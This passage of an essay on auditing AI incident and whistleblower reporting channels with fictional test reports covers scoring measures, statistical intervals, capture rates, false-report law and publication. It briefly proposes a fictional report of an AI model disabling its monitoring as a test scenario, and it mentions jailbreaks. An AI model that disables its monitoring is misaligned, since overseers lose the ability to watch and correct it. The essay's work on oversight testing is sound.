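| Receipt | The office records the whole report and issues a case number | The receipt and the office's records |
| Classification | The recorded type and severity match the key | The office's records |
| Escalation | It reaches the right person by the deadline | The office's records |
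| Reply | The sender gets an accurate and useful answer in time | The tester's inbox |
| Confidentiality | Only authorised staff learn who sent it | Access logs, and any unexpected contact |

To check confidentiality, the tester could give each sender an email address that appears nowhere else. If a company named in the report writes to that address, someone has leaked the address. Receiving no email is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a leak may not lead to an email.

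A report counts as correctly handled only if it passes every measure that applies to it. The tester should still keep the six scores separate, because a broken form and a badly trained reviewer need different fixes.

### Sending the reports and removing them afterwards

Testers should use a computer to schedule each report, including on nights, weekends and holidays. Soltes stopped waiting for a reply after two weeks, but one firm answered after three weeks, apologising that "something happened with the mailbox". That is too late for someone who needs urgent advice, but a late reply is different from none, so testers should keep checking and record late replies separately.

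One trusted person, the custodian, should hold the list of test reports and be reachable at all times. Before staff act on a severe report, for example by calling the police or contacting a company, they would check with the custodian, who would tell them if it was a test. Milder test reports can run until their deadlines, and the custodian can reveal them together at the end so that staff don't learn what to look for.

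The office should then mark the test reports and exclude them from its statistics. When there are few real reports, five test reports left in the count could look like a trend. These statistics may be passed on, since EU countries send the Commission yearly counts of whistleblower reports and of the investigations that followed, if they have national figures. California's first yearly summaries are due from January 2027. The office should not delete the test reports, because they are evidence of how it performed, and in the EU the duty to keep records may cover them.

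Testing a public database takes more care, because a journalist could quote a fictional incident within hours. An editor at the database would have to act as custodian and stop each test report before publication. Any office that trains sorting software on old reports should also exclude the fictional ones from the training data.

The number of fictional reports the office finds and excludes must also match the number the tester sent. If the tester sent 60 and the office can find only 52, it has either lost the other eight or filed them where nobody has looked.

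### What 60 reports can show

Suppose an office handles 45 of 60 test reports correctly, or 75%. A different 60 would have given a slightly different result by chance. The Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty, has the limits:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of reports, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 60, the interval runs from 63% to 84%, so the office could be mishandling anywhere from 16% to 37% of reports.

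Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. An office that mishandles 5% of reports still has almost a 5% chance of getting 60 in a row right:

0.95^60 = 0.046

With no failures in 60, then, the true failure rate could still be about 5%.

The figures for severe reports are much less certain because there are fewer of them. If 12 of the 60 are severe and the office handles nine of those correctly, the rate is again 75%, but the interval runs from 47% to 91%. Even if it handles all 12 correctly, the failure rate for severe reports could still be as high as 22%. A tester would need 29 severe reports without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 10% with similar confidence, and 59 to rule out a rate above 5%.

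A tester can deal with this by sending more severe reports than the channel normally gets. Suppose that half of the 60 are severe, and that the office handles 18 of those 30 correctly and 27 of the 30 ordinary ones. The total is still 45 of 60. But if only a tenth of real reports are severe, the share of all real reports that it handles correctly would be closer to:

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90% = 87%

The 87% figure describes the channel's everyday work. For disasters, the relevant figure is 60%, with an interval from 42% to 75%.

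These intervals assume that each report is a separate trial. If the tester sends 12 stories five times each, an employee who misunderstands a story once will probably misunderstand it again. A common adjustment is:

effective number of reports = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of times the tester sends each story, and r measures how alike the results are for the same story, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If r is 0.3, the 60 reports give as much information as 27 separate ones, and the interval around 75% widens to 56–87%. Writing 60 different stories takes more work, but it makes the result more precise and the test harder to spot.

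### From a test result to a capture rate

Fictional reports test only intake and triage, the last two of the five stages between a harm and an official who can act. Out-of-scope and borderline reports show whether staff apply the scope rules correctly, but not how many real harms those rules exclude.

To get a capture rate, the tester must combine the result with an estimate for the first three stages. This could come from a search of records or, if two suitable lists exist, from capture-recapture. Suppose that investigators search records at a random sample of clinics and find 200 harms that the channel exists to catch. They ask the clinics' staff and patients who reported what, so that reports the office lost still count. In 12 cases, or 6%, someone had sent a report that met the channel's rules. If all 60 test reports were also within the rules and resembled real ones, then:

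capture rate = 6% × 75% = 4.5%

Both figures are uncertain, and multiplying them combines their errors. Multiplying the two lowest values and then the two highest would give too wide a range, because two independent estimates are unlikely to be at their extremes together. It is better to add the variances of their logarithms. For a share p that comes from x successes, this variance is roughly (1 − p)/x:

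0.94/12 + 0.25/45 = 0.078 + 0.006 = 0.084

The square root is 0.29. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.57, and e^0.57 is about 1.76. Dividing and multiplying 4.5% by 1.76 gives a 95% interval from about 2.6% to 7.9%.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 12 reported harms. Sending 600 test reports instead of 60 would hardly change the interval, which would run from 2.6% to 7.8%. Finding 2,000 harms instead of 200 would narrow it to 3.6–5.6% if people had reported the same share of them. Once a test has found the faults at intake and triage, any money left for measuring the capture rate would be better spent on the record search.

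The interval doesn't account for systematic errors, which also multiply. Suppose the investigators missed 67 unreported harms, so the true reporting rate is 4.5% instead of 6%. Suppose also that real reports are more confusing than the fictional ones, and staff handle only 60% of them correctly. The capture rate would then be 2.7% instead of 4.5%, and larger samples would not reveal the mistake.

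### The law on false reports

Sending a false report to a government office can be a crime, and none of the laws below contains an explicit exception for research. A tester needs a lawyer's advice before sending anything.

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. A test report to the FDA would be deliberately false and intended to affect what officials do, so an outside researcher would be relying on prosecutors' good sense to avoid being charged. Written permission from the agency would make a prosecution much harder to justify.

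A separate federal hoax law, reproduced by FindLaw, covers believable false information about certain grave crimes, including those involving biological weapons, chemical weapons or terrorism. The sender can also be liable for the cost of the emergency response. The law exempts authorised investigations by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not researchers or private auditors. This makes it legally risky to test reports of AI help with such weapons, even though that is one of the dangers SB 53 is meant to catch and mishandling a real report could be disastrous. Most testers can test escalation more safely with a fictional report of a model that disables its monitoring, with no weapon and nobody in immediate danger.

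California also forbids knowingly false reports of an "emergency" to any state agency, which would include Cal OES. FindLaw's text of the law defines an emergency as a situation that could bring out emergency vehicles, lead to an evacuation or set off the state's alert system. That definition would cover a report that an AI system is currently tampering with a water supply, but it should not cover a report about a chatbot's bad advice last month. The penalty is up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and it is higher if the response leads to death or serious injury.

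A fictional report to the attorney general's whistleblower hotline could be illegal. The *2024 California Code* (Justia, 2024) makes it a misdemeanour to tell the attorney general that someone has committed a crime while knowing this is false. A test of the hotline should therefore describe a danger without accusing anyone of a crime.

In the EU, the directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information through whistleblower channels, and to provide for compensation for any damage. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Chapter XII* also sets fines for misleading the authorities, of up to €7.5 million or, for companies, 1% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. These fines apply to information given "in reply to a request", so they don't seem to cover an unsolicited test report. But a tester who answers an official's questions with more fiction might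 be at risk, which is another reason to stop when staff ask for details.

Hypothetical questions like Soltes's carry less legal risk, but they can't show whether staff recognise an urgent report. Severe scenarios need written authority. Without permission, outsiders should probably only check that forms and telephone lines work and ask mild questions.

### Staff time, emergencies and trust

Fictional reports take time that staff could spend on real ones. If each takes two hours, 60 take 120 hours, or about three weeks of one person's work. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding out that a form has been broken for a year, but it would be excessive every month.

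A more serious objection is that a test could delay the response to a real emergency. The custodian should allow only one severe test report to be open at a time, and should suspend the test when the office is unusually busy. Testers should not use any telephone line that also takes ambulance, fire or police calls. The results will look slightly better than the office's normal performance, because the test will miss the days when the office is overwhelmed. That bias is worth accepting, since a test that contributed to someone's death would be indefensible.

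Employees may also feel that their employer is spying on them. Soltes's university decided that his study was not research on human subjects because he was writing to firms. But people at those firms read the messages and could have got into trouble over their answers. The office should tell staff that tests will happen at some point in the year, and promise not to punish honest mistakes. It can't promise to ignore everything the tests reveal, though. When a Labor Department investigator lied to one of GAO's fictional workers about checking a tax database, GAO referred the matter to the department's inspector general.

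Employees who know about the tests may start looking for them. Extra care would do no harm, but they might dismiss a real report as a fake. No one should be allowed to close a report because it looks like a test, and anyone unsure whether a severe report is real can ask the custodian. After the testing ends, but before staff see the list of test reports, they could name the ones they suspected. If they identify most of them, the result shows how they behave when they know they are being tested.

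The public may also lose trust. An employee of an AI company might worry that officials will treat a genuine warning as a test. The office should state publicly that it treats every report as real, and testers should never impersonate a real person or contact real victims.

### Who should know, and who should run the test

| | Announced drill | Authorised secret test | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
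| Who knows | Everyone | The head of the office and the custodian | Nobody at the office |
| What it shows | What staff can do when they are ready | What staff normally do | What an ordinary sender experiences |
| Access to records | Full | Full | Usually none |
| Legal risk | Very low | Low, with written permission | Highest |
| Main weakness | Staff are at their best | The head may warn staff or bury the result | It can't follow a report inside the office |

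Testing of a new channel should begin with an announced drill, which will reveal missing procedures and broken links without deceiving anyone. An authorised secret test is the best way to get the figures needed to calculate a capture rate. Independent tests are mainly useful for checking offices that refuse to test themselves or always report excellent results.

A public auditor can combine independence with access to records, as GAO did in its test of the wage division. More recently, GAO used 20 fictional people to test the federal health-insurance marketplace (Bagdoyan, 2025, *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*). GAO tried to act as ordinary consumers would, and 18 of the 20 still had subsidised coverage in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month. Bagdoyan calls the results illustrative and does not generalise from them to other applicants. Testers of AI channels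 should not generalise from their results either, unless they have drawn a representative sample.

GAO could test federal AI channels the same way, and state auditors could test those in California and New York. In the EU, the directive already requires national authorities to review their procedures for whistleblower reports at least every three years, and a mystery test could be part of that review. California has good reason to start soon. *Trust but Verify* lists how officials triage incident information among the state's first choices in putting SB 53 into practice, and procedures are easiest to change before people get used to them.

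Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to create another channel, for AI labs to warn the US government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). So few labs will use it that an anonymous tester could not pass as one of them. A lab could instead send a warning that only one person on each side knows is fictional. The first test should take place before the system opens.

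For company channels, the obvious candidates are the outside auditors that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire by 31 December 2026. Their stated task is to "monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The report does not mention reporting channels. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

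Each company could add a channel test to its auditor's contract at little cost. The auditor would send fictional reports to the user form and the internal employee channel, with permission from a director who doesn't manage either channel. The results should go straight to the independent board committee that each company aims to convene by 31 January 2027. The company would still choose and pay the auditor, so a regulator should occasionally repeat some of the tests.

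Soltes also suggests that the FBI could test a company's hotline before prosecutors decide whether the company deserves credit for having one. A company that can't predict when this will happen has a reason to keep its hotline working. The hoax law's exemption also protects law-enforcement agencies most clearly. But employees might trust an anonymous channel less if they knew the police were writing to it, so these tests are better done occasionally than routinely.

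### What to publish

The tester should publish how many reports it sent and when, how it chose the channels, who authorised and paid for the work, and the results for each measure and level of severity, with uncertainty intervals. It should also publish the answer key, so that readers can challenge it, and some of the scenarios, keeping the rest for later tests. Agreeing in writing before the test on what will be published would stop an office from withholding results that embarrass it.

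GAO also released recordings of some of its calls. Its follow-up report used them to illustrate how staff had encouraged workers to resolve problems themselves, sent most calls to voicemail and given conflicting instructions about how to file a complaint. Recordings are more persuasive than percentages, but colleagues may recognise a staff member's voice, so transcripts without names would usually be fairer. Published results should name public offices. Because the firms in Soltes's study stayed anonymous, their employees could not find out whether their own hotline was broken. A company that authorises a test could agree to publication from the start.

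Rankings would be misleading with samples this small. If one channel handles 45 of 60 reports correctly and another handles 51, the gap is ten percentage points, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in the first channel's favour to 24 in the second's. Comparing one channel's results from consecutive years has the same problem.

Published results should come with a deadline for repairs and another test after that deadline. GAO sent fictional applicants to the health-insurance marketplace between 2014 and 2016 and published its findings. When it repeated the test for 2024 and 2025, the marketplace approved nearly all of the fictional applicants, much as it had before.
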